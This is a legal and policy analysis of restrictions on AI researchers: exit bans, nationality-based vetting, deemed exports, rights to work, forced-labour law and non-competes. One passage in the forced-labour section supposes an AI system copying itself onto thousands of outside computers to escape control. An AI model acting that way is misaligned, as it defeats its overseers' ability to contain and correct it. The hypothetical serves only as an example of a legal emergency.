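The American government once ordered the deportation of the scientist Qian Xuesen while also barring him from leaving. Qian came from China in 1935, helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and questioned captured German rocket engineers for the US military in 1945. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. In June 1950, officials revoked his security clearance because he had allegedly belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. He could no longer do much of his work and decided to return to China.

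Customs officers seized Qian Xuesen's luggage, and immigration officers detained him for about two weeks. In 1951 immigration officers ruled that he could be deported as a former communist, but another order kept him in the country because his knowledge might help an enemy. For about five years he taught at the California Institute of Technology and needed permission to travel beyond Los Angeles County. He left in September 1955, while American and Chinese diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the return of each other's citizens. The following year he became head of China's new missile research academy. China launched its first ballistic missile in 1960 and one with a nuclear warhead in 1966.

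By 1955 American officials considered his classified knowledge largely out of date, so in that narrow sense the delay worked. But he still knew how to train engineers, choose problems and run a large research programme, and China had few people who could do this. A waiting period long enough for secrets to become outdated may do little to prevent the transfer of tacit knowledge.

Qian's case only partly supports the common claim that America gave China its missiles by driving him out. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had wanted to keep him in the country, later called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian's citizenship application suggests that he might have stayed if officials had left him alone, but nobody can be sure, because he also had an elderly father in China. China also had Soviet help with the missiles. The Soviet Union supplied rockets, plans and advisers,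 and the missile of 1960 was a copy of a Soviet one.

The case also does not show that an exit ban can never work, because a supporter could argue that the mistake was letting him go. But keeping him for life would have destroyed the essence of his right to leave, even though no court had convicted him of a crime.

Federal regulations still let officers stop a foreigner from leaving the United States if an enemy or potential enemy might use the person's "technical or scientific training and knowledge" against American military operations. The person can ask for a hearing. No similar regulation stops American citizens from leaving because of their training. A ban based only on what a foreign AI researcher knows would have the same fault that the Committee criticised in bans on holders of state secrets, and it would also discriminate by nationality.

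### The China Initiative

Scientists may also leave because they fear prosecution. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage on China's behalf. Prosecutors increasingly used it to charge academics with failing to disclose Chinese grants or posts. The department never published a full list of cases, so in 2021 *MIT Technology Review* compiled its own from court records. It counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, roughly a quarter of whom had been convicted. That share is low partly because many defendants, including accused hackers, were in China, beyond the courts' reach. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

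Some of the China Initiative cases involved real spies. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. But many of the cases against academics collapsed. Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen who researched nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee, spent more than a year under house arrest. His first trial ended without a verdict, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022. The Justice Department ended the initiative a month later. Its head of national security, Matthew Olsen, said he had found no bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping them under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

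The best-known study of the effects is *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues. They used the addresses on scientific papers to identify scientists of Chinese descent who started their careers in the United States and then moved abroad. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and it grew faster after the initiative began. They also analysed a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities from December 2021 to March 2022. Of these, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had thought about leaving the country.

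The survey is good evidence that many scientists were afraid, though those with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. It is harder to say how much of the rise in departures after 2018 the initiative caused, because the pandemic, visa problems and better jobs in China came in the same years. The initiative could still plausibly have led researchers to leave. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a researcher who loses American funding on security grounds still has the idea, and now has more reason to look for money elsewhere.

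### The deemed-export rule

American law already treats some foreign employees differently. If a company shares controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulation uses the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". An engineer who was born in Iran and later became Canadian therefore counts as Canadian. US citizens, green-card holders and recognised refugees do not count as foreign.

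A chip company that wants to show a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese engineer on a work visa may need a licence naming that engineer. The application includes the engineer's résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be diverted. The company must keep the engineer away from the process until officials decide. The rule does not stop anyone from leaving the country or cover published information.

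How the rule applies to AI models has been less clear. The Biden administration planned a control category for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but the Trump administration rescinded that plan in May 2025. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that this included its own foreign employees. The company could not sort its customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the department withdrew the requirement, including for deemed exports, on 30 June.

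The letter's legal basis was weak. It cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied equally to a British or Japanese employee. The *Harvard Law Review* essay also questions whether using a model counts as receiving technology, since a user sees only the answers. Employees who work directly with the weights probably do receive technology, so a narrower order covering only them would be easier to defend in court.

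According to Just Security, government officials had earlier suggested going further and barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models altogether, but they dropped the idea after the industry objected.

### Treating nationals of rival states differently

The main argument for such rules is that a rival government can compel or pressure its own citizens to help it. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and the authorities can put pressure on relatives who still live there. A Chinese citizen who takes a secret home is also beyond the reach of American courts, because China does not extradite its nationals. In a recent case, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets for the benefit of China's government, according to Falconer (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of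 stealing AI secrets for China*.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI after the company found a recording device in a conference room (Compton and Casiano, 2026, *Saudi national accused of planting recording device in OpenAI executive conference room*). He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for three days later (Vartabedian, 2026, *OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for allegedly bugging conference room*). By 18 October prosecutors had not charged him with spying for a foreign government. Some investors and executives responded by urging the industry to hire American citizens. But the FBI was able to stop this engineer without a rule about Saudis because it had evidence about him.

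The main legal objection comes from Article 26 of the ICCPR, which guarantees everyone equal protection of the law and forbids discrimination on grounds such as race, national origin or "other status". The Human Rights Committee has held that nationality can count as "other status". In *Gueye v. France* (1989), 743 retired Senegalese soldiers complained that France paid them smaller pensions than French veterans. The Committee found this discriminatory because the men had earned their pensions by the same service. A state may still treat people differently if its criteria are reasonable and objective and its aim is legitimate. When the United States ratified the ICCPR, it recorded its understanding that a distinction is acceptable if it is at least rationally related to a legitimate government aim, which is an easier standard for a state to meet.

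Nationality is an objective criterion but often a poor guide to risk. For example, a ban on Chinese nationals would stop a Chinese engineer who has lived in California for twelve years and has no close family in China. It would miss an American engineer who knows the same training method, has large debts and is secretly negotiating with a laboratory in Shenzhen. Britain's highest court considered a similar mismatch in 2004, when it reviewed a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial but not British ones. The judges ruled against the government by eight to one, partly because some British citizens posed the same threat and remained free.

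Nationality is therefore a better reason to look more closely at someone than to exclude them. Just Security recommends vetting that becomes stricter as an employee's access becomes more sensitive. Most staff would need only basic checks, while the few who could move raw model weights would face detailed scrutiny. One US arms export rule provides a model. Under it, companies must screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business interests or continuing ties to those countries' agents. Companies can also apply many precautions to everyone. At Meta, for example, staff from other departments cannot enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

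Vetting can discriminate by nationality indirectly. A researcher who emigrated from a rival state is much more likely than a native-born colleague to visit that state regularly and phone people there, simply because her parents live there. If the vetting officer counts each visit as a warning sign, the result may be close to a ban on her nationality. To satisfy Article 26, the officer would need to look for further evidence of risk, such as unexplained payments or threats against a relative by that state's security services.

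The researcher would also need a chance to answer. California law gives job candidates the right to ask for a copy of certain background reports, and critics say this stops companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that the government could withhold the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. That would protect intelligence sources, but a researcher who lost her project because officials had confused her with someone of the same name might never find out why.

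## The right to choose one's work and to leave a job

Human rights law gives a researcher little protection against losing a particular job, more against losing her profession, and the most against being forced to work. A researcher who fails a security check may lose one project or job, but if every frontier AI company relied on the same check, she would lose her profession. A government might also order her to stay in her job because it fears where she would go next.

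### What the right protects

Article 6 of the ICESCR protects everyone's opportunity to earn a living by work that they freely choose or accept. *General Comment No. 18* (2006), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, explains that this is not an absolute right to obtain employment, so a researcher cannot demand that Google DeepMind hire her. The state must not force her to work, unfairly deprive her of work or discriminate against her in access to it, and it must stop companies from doing any of these things.

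A United Nations (2003) background paper for the comment described the right as having two linked sides, that nobody may force a person to do work she has not chosen or hinder her from doing work she has chosen. Taken literally, the ban on hindering would rule out medical licences, so in practice the dispute is about which hindrances a state can justify under the ICESCR's general welfare clause.

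General Comment 18, from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, would matter to governments negotiating a halt to AI research. It sets a strong presumption against backward steps, such as denying particular individuals or groups access to employment. A state that deliberately takes such a step must prove that it considered all the alternatives. A state also violates Article 6 if it ignores the right to work when it makes agreements with other states, so governments negotiating a security treaty would have to consider the jobs researchers would lose. The Committee also calls for a way to compensate people who lose their employment. These duties bind China and Britain, but not the United States.

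Europe has two similar provisions. Article 15 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to work and to pursue a freely chosen or accepted occupation. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law, so it would cover an EU regulation on AI researchers but not a French law that does not implement EU law. Article 1(2) of the European Social Charter, a Council of Europe treaty, requires governments to protect a worker's right to earn a living "in an occupation freely entered upon".

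### Lithuania's former KGB officers

Someone who loses one job can usually use the same skills elsewhere, but a 1999 Lithuanian law made that much harder for former officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB Act barred them for ten years from public office and many private jobs. They could not work as lawyers, notaries or teachers, in banks, security companies or communications, or on "strategic economic projects". The ban applied to people who had held any of 395 KGB positions on a government list, with some exceptions, such as for those who had investigated only ordinary crimes.

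The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sidabras and Džiautas v. Lithuania* (2004) concerned two of these officers. Juozas Sidabras had left the KGB in 1986 and later become a tax inspector. Kęstutis Džiautas, a prosecutor who investigated organised crime, had studied at a KGB school in Moscow and then worked for the KGB for five months while, he said, secretly informing for the Lithuanian authorities. Both men lost their posts in 1999, but they complained to the Court only about the private-sector jobs that the Act barred them from until 2009.

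Lithuania replied that the European Convention contains no right to choose a profession. The Court agreed, but held that a far-reaching ban on private employment affects a person's private life, which Article 8 of the Convention protects. People form many of their relationships at work, and the ban had made it seriously difficult for the two men to earn a living. A researcher in London could rely on this reasoning.

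The Court accepted that Lithuania was pursuing legitimate aims, including national security, after decades of Soviet rule. But it found the ban disproportionate, and therefore discriminatory, for three main reasons. First, a state can require loyalty from its officials, but private companies do not exercise state power, so disloyalty cannot justify a ban on private work in the same way, even at companies important to national security. Second, except for lawyers and notaries, the Act did not define the forbidden jobs, and nobody could tell how each of them threatened the state. A job in "communications systems" might mean running a telephone exchange or answering customers' complaints. Third, the law came late, 13 years after Sidabras left the KGB and nine years after Džiautas did.

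Judge Thomassen (2004), in her partly dissenting opinion, doubted that discrimination was the right test. This matters for AI because a law that bans everyone from dangerous research does not single out a group as Lithuania's law did. A researcher challenging such a ban might do better to argue that it interferes too much with her private life than that it discriminates.

Legal victories did not quickly solve the officers' problems. *Former KGB Officer Wins Case Against Lithuania* (Monaghan, 2015) reported that Raimundas Rainys lost his job as a lawyer for a telecommunications company in 2000 and won a judgment 15 years later. Sidabras and Džiautas lost their second complaint in the same judgment.

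Lithuania was worried about disloyal people, whereas an AI ban would mainly concern dangerous work. The 2004 judgment therefore gives only weak support for challenging the research ban that Scher and colleagues propose, which would leave people free to build medical systems. It would help much more in challenging a law that kept former frontier researchers out of "the technology sector" for ten years in case they went back to forbidden work. Some cases would fall in between. A topic ban might have little effect on a researcher who can easily switch to climate modelling, but end the career of a colleague who has spent 15 years only on training methods.

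### Licences and closed lists under the Pharmacy judgment

In its *Apotheken-decision* (1958), usually known in English as the Pharmacy judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) developed a scale that is useful for judging milder rules. Bavaria allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed it and it would not seriously damage the business of nearby pharmacies. Officials refused to let a qualified pharmacist open one in the small town of Traunreut because the town already had a pharmacy. He challenged the refusal under Article 12 of the German constitution, which protects the free choice of occupation.

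The judges held that a rule needs more justification as it moves from how people do a job towards who may enter it:

| Kind of rule | Example for pharmacists | Example for AI researchers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do the job | Opening hours | Keeping records of large training runs | Sensible reasons of public interest and no excessive burden |
| Entry conditions that applicants can meet by their own efforts | A pharmacy degree | A licence for everyone who passes a safety exam | An especially important public interest, and conditions proportionate to doing the job properly |
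| Entry conditions that applicants cannot influence | A limit on the number of pharmacies | A fixed number of licences | A serious danger, "provable or highly probable", to a public interest of the highest importance |

Lawmakers must also choose the mildest kind of rule that works. They may adopt a stricter kind only if they show that the milder one would very probably fail.

The BVerfG explained that it was so strict about conditions applicants cannot influence because these can exclude someone who has met every requirement, a loss that is greater the longer and more specialised the person's training was. Such conditions also raise the suspicion that their real purpose is to protect people already in the business from competition. The pharmacist won, and the court concluded that the constitution allowed no such limits on opening pharmacies, as reproduced on juraexamen.info, a German website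 for law students.

An AI researcher licence could fall at different points on this scale. Requiring an exam in security and safe training practice, open to everyone, would be fairly easy to justify. Refusing a licence because an applicant's parents live in a rival state would be harder to justify, since the applicant cannot change that. A licence could also shut out all newcomers by accident, if applicants needed two years' experience at a frontier laboratory and only licence holders could work there. A trainee licence would let newcomers gain that experience.

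A closed list of approved laboratories would face the strictest test. Suppose a law allows frontier research at only five named companies, and a researcher in Munich passes every check but all five reject her. She cannot practise her profession, however well qualified she is, because no other company may hire her to do it. The court's suspicion about competition would also be strong, since the five companies would profit from excluding rivals and might well have advised the government on the law. An open list, which any laboratory could join by meeting published security standards, would be much easier to defend.

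The government would argue that it was protecting human life, which is certainly an important enough aim. It would have difficulty proving the danger, since experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. It would also have to act consistently. In 2006 the BVerfG ruled against Bavaria's monopoly on sports betting because the state said it was fighting addiction while it advertised its own bets. The same criticism would apply to a closed list if the government called frontier AI too dangerous for outsiders but let the five approved companies build ever more powerful systems.

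### An order not to resign

Suppose instead that a government forbids the 150 people it considers most important to frontier AI to resign, and threatens to imprison any who do. The main treaty on this is the *Forced Labour Convention, 1930* (Convention 29) of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. It defines forced labour as work that a person has not offered to do voluntarily and that someone demands "under the menace of any penalty".

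Better Work (2013), a factory inspection programme run partly by the ILO, explains that consent to a job includes the freedom to leave later, after reasonable notice, so a government could not rely on the fact that researchers took their jobs voluntarily. The ILO's *Eradication of forced labour* (2007), a survey by its expert committee, lists restrictions on leaving a job among the kinds of forced labour that states impose. Better Work's guidance for inspectors (2013) counts threats to deport workers who want to leave as a penalty, so a government could not avoid the ban on forced labour by threatening to cancel foreign researchers' visas instead of imprisoning them.

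China ratified Convention 29 in 2022. The United States has not, but Article 8 of the ICCPR also forbids forced labour, and the Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the US Supreme Court described the right to change employers as workers' general defence against oppressive pay and conditions. Both countries have also ratified the ILO's Convention 105 of 1957, which forbids forced labour for certain purposes, including economic development and labour discipline. An order that kept researchers at work to win a commercial race would therefore be unlawful in either country.

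Convention 29 and the ICCPR both make an exception for emergencies. Convention 29's exception covers war, fire, flood, famine, epidemics and any other circumstance that would endanger the existence or well-being of the population. The ILO committee interprets this narrowly. The event must be sudden and unforeseen and require an immediate response, and the state may demand only the work strictly needed to counter an imminent danger. The committee criticised laws that let governments call up workers in an economic crisis or to build roads, and said that a formal decision should end the duty to work once the emergency is over.

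An AI emergency could meet this standard. If a system had copied itself onto thousands of outside computers and only six engineers knew how to find the copies, a government could probably order those engineers to keep working for four days. It could not use the same exception to keep them in their jobs until superintelligence no longer posed a danger, because that might take decades. Britain's 1941 rules, under which workers in essential industries needed an official's permission to leave, are a weak precedent for the longer restriction, because Britain was under attack and war is one of the emergencies that Convention 29 names.

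A ban on resigning is also a poor way to contain know-how. If the government fears that a researcher will join a foreign laboratory, it could try to restrict that one move, for example with a waiting period, and still let her resign. Making her stay would expose her to new secrets and keep her skills up to date, so she would be more valuable to the foreign laboratory when she left. She might also do her work badly on purpose, and only colleagues with similar skills would be likely to notice.

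Governments can lawfully give people reasons to stay, such as higher pay, and can sometimes ask for a period of service in return for training. In *Chitos v. Greece* (2015), a military doctor had to pay the state more than €100,000 to leave before his agreed service ended. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Greece could recover some of its costs, but found the burden on him so heavy that it violated the ban on forced labour. A 1970 ILO recommendation allows, as an exception, compulsory service by young people who agreed to it in advance in exchange for education, normally for no more than two years and not for private benefit. On that model, a state might pay for a doctorate in return for two years at a public AI safety institute, but not at a private company.

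### Weaker protection against exclusion in the United States

American courts usually uphold a rule about entry to an occupation if it is rationally connected to a legitimate aim, so they would probably uphold a licensing requirement for AI researchers. The government can also close a field without a licensing law by controlling security clearances.

In 1953 the US Navy withdrew William Greene's access to secrets because of his supposed communist sympathies in the 1940s, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's judgment in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). Greene was an aeronautical engineer who ran a company that built equipment for the Navy. He said that the communists in question were his former wife's friends and that he had visited the Soviet embassy to sell his company's products. The hearing board relied on reports from informants whom neither he nor the board ever met. His company had to dismiss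 him. Because most aviation work depended on military contracts, the best job he could find was as a draughtsman with an architectural firm, at about $4,400 a year instead of $18,000.

The Supreme Court said that the Fifth Amendment protects the freedom to follow a chosen profession without unreasonable government interference. But it did not decide whether the Navy had violated that freedom. Greene won on the narrower ground that neither Congress nor the President had explicitly authorised a programme that took away people's careers without letting them question the witnesses. President Eisenhower gave that authority in a 1960 executive order, which gave contractors' employees a right to question witnesses, with exceptions for secret sources.

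How much a person loses can matter in American law too. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four against Rachel Brawner, a cook at a cafeteria inside a naval weapons factory. The commander had barred her from the site on security grounds without a hearing. She lost largely because she could still work as a cook anywhere else.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) gave officials much more freedom. Thomas Egan lost a labourer's job at a submarine base when the Navy refused him a clearance, citing his criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. The Court held that the board which hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons. It said that nobody has a "right" to a clearance and that outsiders are badly placed to judge predictions about who might reveal secrets.

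Fisher's *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009) points out that *Egan* was originally about what Congress meant in a statute, although officials now cite it to support sweeping presidential powers. Courts have often applied it broadly. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), for example, the Ninth Circuit rejected a woman's claim that officials had revoked her security clearance without due process, holding that she had no constitutionally protected interest in keeping it. The law is less clear when someone alleges discrimination or punishment for free speech, which FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* calls a recurring source of confusion.

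Most AI company staff do not need a clearance today, but if the government classified frontier AI research, researchers would need one to practise their profession. An official could refuse a researcher a clearance because she had close relatives in a hostile country, an example the Supreme Court gave in *Egan*. She would lose as much as Greene did, and an American court would probably not examine whether the official's prediction about her was reasonable.

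## Non-competes, cooling-off periods and bans on foreign employers

A refused clearance can keep a researcher out of her profession indefinitely. More often, employers and governments only bar her from working for certain employers for a time, and leave her free to resign and travel. Companies impose these restrictions by contract, and governments by statute or export rule.

### What makes a non-compete enforceable

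Suppose a researcher in London signs a contract that bars her from working for a competing AI company for six months after she leaves. If she joins one in the second month, her former employer can ask a court to order her to stop, and can claim damages. Under English law, the employer must show that the clause protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, duration and geographical area, as the law firm Ward Hadaway explains in *Restrictive covenants and reform*.

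Under English law, an employer has a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets and customer relationships, but it may not stop a former employee from using his own skill, even if he acquired that skill at the employer's expense. The House of Lords drew this distinction in *Herbert Morris v Saxelby* (1916), where a maker of lifting machinery tried to ban an engineer, who had joined the company from school, from working for competitors anywhere in the United Kingdom for seven years. The court refused to enforce the ban. Much tacit knowledge in AI looks like skill of this kind. For example, a training lead's sense of when a run is going wrong is closer to the engineer's ability than to a secret list of settings.

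In practice, a non-compete can still keep a researcher's skills from a rival. In *Littlewoods v Harris* (1977), the Court of Appeal upheld one partly because it is hard to prove that someone has used a secret in a new job. An AI company could make the same argument about an unpublished training method. If it won, the non-compete would keep the researcher's skills from competitors along with the secret.

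The clause must also be no wider than the interest requires. A ban on joining another company's model-training team is easier to defend than a ban on working for any technology company. The British Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) notes that courts are likely to accept a clause lasting more than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances.

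Germany, France and Italy require employers to pay former employees for the period of a non-compete, but English law does not. British companies can achieve much the same result through garden leave, in which an employee who has resigned stays at home on full pay until her notice period ends. She remains an employee during that time, so she owes the company loyalty and cannot start work for a rival.

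Few researchers challenge a non-compete in court, where the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs. The UK Department for Business and Trade is concerned that workers obey clauses that no judge would enforce. In a survey it cites, about half of respondents thought their employer would be likely to enforce a non-compete.

### Non-competes at AI companies

The best-known AI example is Google DeepMind, which barred people from joining rivals for up to a year while still paying their salaries, according to former employees' accounts published by Business Insider in April 2025. Two of them said that six months was common, including for people who had worked on Google's Gemini models, and that some senior researchers had a year, according to Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. The length depended partly on how long the person had worked there and how important they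 were to the company. Google defended the clauses as standard. Critics said the clauses could drive researchers abroad, as TechRepublic reported in *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025).

A salary does not make up for everything a researcher loses in that year. She cannot practise on the newest systems, and a rival that needs someone now may hire somebody else.

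Google's researchers in California can leave much more easily. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, announced in June 2026 that he was moving from Google DeepMind to OpenAI. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his start-up's team back. Two months later Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to start a company, Discovery Loop, with several colleagues who left with him, Fortune (2026) reported. Both men had long worked in California, where Google could not have used a non-compete to stop them.

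British start-ups complain about this difference. In September 2026, 22 founders and executives, many from AI companies, signed an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). InternetUA reported that Inherent Labs, founded by former DeepMind employees, published the letter. The signatories called job mobility a collective action problem, because no company wants to give up its restrictions while its competitors keep theirs.

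### The law in late 2026

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872, with an exception for people who sell a business. A 2023 law extended this to agreements signed elsewhere. A DeepMind researcher who moved from London to San Francisco could therefore ask a Californian court to disregard her non-compete. But DeepMind could still ask an English court to enforce it, and she might face penalties if she ignored the court's order and later returned to England. AI companies in the United States have also turned to trade-secret lawsuits against competitors and former employees, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

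The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, tried to ban nearly all non-competes nationwide in 2024. Its rule would have cancelled about 30 million contracts. It never took effect, because federal courts found that the FTC had exceeded its legal authority and, according to Orrick (2026), that the rule was arbitrary. The agency dropped its appeals in September 2025. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson agreed that employers sometimes abuse non-competes but said the FTC would pursue individual cases instead, starting with a pet cremation company. The agency formally removed the rule in February 2026 (FTC, *Revision of the Negative Option Rule, Withdrawal of the CARS Rule*, 2026).

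State law therefore still governs non-competes, and the states differ widely. Since July 2025, Florida has let employers hold many high earners to non-competes of up to four years. A researcher in Miami could be kept out of her field for that long, while a colleague in San Francisco could join a competitor immediately.

Britain is moving towards California's position. Around five million employees in Great Britain have non-compete clauses in their contracts, typically lasting about six months. On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the clauses a "drag on innovation" and promised a law to stop them from keeping promising start-ups from hiring, according to Ingham (2026), in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*. Banks and consultancies want reform but not abolition. The government has not decided what the law will contain, according to the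 barrister Jane McCafferty in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses* (2026). The Budget gave employers little more clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. The 2025 working paper's options included a three-month limit, a complete ban, and a ban only for people below a certain salary. The last option would not help most frontier researchers, who earn far more than any likely threshold.

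A ban on non-competes might also change less than the start-ups hope. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects companies to use longer garden leave instead, though researchers would at least receive their salaries during it. The AI minister has said the government will look at long notice periods too. A British government that wants AI researchers to move freely between companies will find it awkward to argue that their movement endangers the world.

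China's Labour Contract Law allows non-competes only for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality. The restriction can last no more than two years, and the employer must pay compensation every month. If the contract names no amount, the worker can claim 30% of her average monthly pay over the previous year. If the employer fails to pay for three months, she can ask a court to end the restriction. Under a Supreme People's Court interpretation in force since September 2025, a non-compete does not bind a worker who never had access to the employer's secrets. On paper, a Chinese engineer has a stronger claim to payment than a British one, although the British engineer would probably find an unpaid one-year non-compete easier to challenge in court than a paid one.

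### Who bears the cost of a year out of work

Take a researcher who earns $1 million a year and has an offer of $1.5 million from a rival. Her contract keeps her out of AI work for 12 months and she takes no other job. The cost depends on how much her former employer has to pay her:

| Pay during the 12 months | Former employer pays | She loses, compared with her old salary | She loses, compared with the rival's offer |
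|---|---|---|---|
| Full salary, as reported at DeepMind | $1 million | Nothing | $500,000 |
| Half, the German minimum | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million |
| 30%, the Chinese default | $300,000 | $700,000 | $1.2 million |
| None | Nothing | $1 million | $1.5 million |

The rival loses a year of her work in every case. If her old employer also cancels her unvested shares, she could lose more than her salary.

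Requiring employers to pay researchers during a restriction compensates them and discourages unnecessary restrictions. A company that has to spend $1 million to keep a researcher at home will consider whether her knowledge is worth that much, and will probably release a junior engineer whose knowledge is worth less. If the restriction is free, the company has little reason to exempt anyone. In 2020 Britain considered making employers pay, but it rejected the idea, and Mondaq reports that the government is not reconsidering it.

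The same reasoning applies to a government that imposes a waiting period to protect the public. If a tenth of the 5,000 technical staff estimated by Scher and colleagues left each year, and the state paid each leaver $1 million to wait 12 months, it would spend $500 million a year. A large state could afford that, but its finance ministry would have good reason to limit how many people the rule covered. If the researchers had to bear the cost, restricting everyone would be much cheaper for the government, but it would also have much more difficulty showing that the burden on each person was proportionate.

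### What the clauses do to mobility

Companies choose who signs a non-compete, so comparing people with and without one is a poor way to measure its effect. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, 2009) uses a change in Michigan law instead. In 1985 the state reformed its competition law and, apparently by accident, repealed a 1905 statute that had made non-competes unenforceable. Nobody seems to have lobbied for the change, so an earlier trend in the job market is unlikely to have caused it. The paper uses patents to track inventors' moves between employers and compares Michigan with states that still did not enforce non-competes.

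After the change, the rate at which Michigan's inventors moved between employers fell by about 8% relative to the other states. The fall was roughly twice as large for inventors whose skills were specific to one company and for those who worked in a narrow technical field. Researchers who train frontier models resemble the inventors in narrow fields, so a non-compete might reduce their movement between employers more than it does for the average engineer.

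The patent data show a move only if the inventor filed patents at both companies, and AI companies keep much of their best work secret instead of patenting it. The estimate also averages inventors who had signed a non-compete with those who had not, so the effect on those who had signed was presumably larger than 8%. Even so, most of the inventors who would have changed employers still did. A modest fall in departures might be enough for a company, but a single departure could defeat a government's attempt to stop a dangerous method from spreading.

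Hawaii made the opposite change in July 2015, when it banned non-competes for employees of technology businesses. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) estimates that the ban increased technology workers' mobility by 11% and the pay of new hires by 4%. Hawaii's technology industry is small and far from its competitors, so the effects might differ in London. But the results are consistent with Michigan's, and the pay rise suggests that workers had been accepting lower wages because they could not easily leave.

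Balasubramanian and colleagues also examined job records from thirty states and found that technology workers were more likely to leave states that enforced non-competes more strictly. *Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), by Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh, found the same thing in the Michigan data. After 1985 more of Michigan's inventors moved to states that did not enforce the clauses, and the effect was stronger among those who collaborated more and had more influential patents.

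These results suggest that a government may not succeed in keeping know-how in the country by keeping it inside companies. A DeepMind researcher whose contract bars her from joining a competitor in London for a year can look for a job in California, where a judge is less likely to enforce the contract. Moving to San Francisco from London requires a visa and is more disruptive than moving there from Detroit, so fewer people would do it, but those with the best offers could do it most easily. A non-compete is also least effective against the employers a government would fear most. A laboratory in Shenzhen could hire her with little risk from an English court, and she would face little risk herself if she did not plan to return.

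Non-competes also seem to slow innovation. In *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei studied every change in state non-compete law from 1991 to 2014. They found that a typical move towards stricter enforcement led to 16% to 19% fewer patents over the next ten years, even though publicly traded companies invested more. They attribute this to ideas spreading less when people change jobs less often. However, the Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 finding that average enforcement is associated with 14% more training in new skills than no enforcement, perhaps because employers expect the people they train to stay.

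Most economists consider the loss of patents harmful, but someone who wanted to slow frontier AI could consider it a benefit, because a method that stays inside one company helps only that company build a stronger system. But non-competes apply to safety research too. Unless the contract made an exception, a researcher who had found a way to detect deception in models would have to wait as long to join a competitor as one who had found a way to train them more cheaply.

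### Waiting periods for former officials

Governments impose waiting periods on their own former staff. The main American law, 18 U.S.C. 207, mostly restricts whom former officials may try to influence, not where they may work. They may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case, such as a contract or an investigation, that they personally worked on. If they did not work on the case but were responsible for it during their last year in government, the ban lasts two years. For one year after leaving, senior officials may not contact their old department on someone else's behalf. The most senior officials, including the Vice President, face a broader two-year ban.

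Suppose a senior official who tests AI models at the Commerce Department resigns on Friday. She can start at OpenAI on Monday and tell her new colleagues what the department's testers look for, but for a year she cannot contact the department to argue for approval of OpenAI's next model. The law makes an exception for passing on scientific or technological information under procedures the department sets, so an engineer can usually still explain to the department how a system works.

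Section 207 also bars senior officials, for one year after leaving office, from representing a foreign government before American officials or helping it to influence them. A former official could still teach that government's engineers how to train a model, as long as she did not help them lobby Washington. Section 207 is a poor precedent for containing know-how because it is meant to prevent corruption, but it shows how narrow a restriction can be when lawmakers identify the exact conduct they fear. Its restrictions last for fixed periods, and former officials are not paid while they apply. The lack of pay is easier to justify when the person can take almost any job.

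### Former intelligence staff and foreign governments

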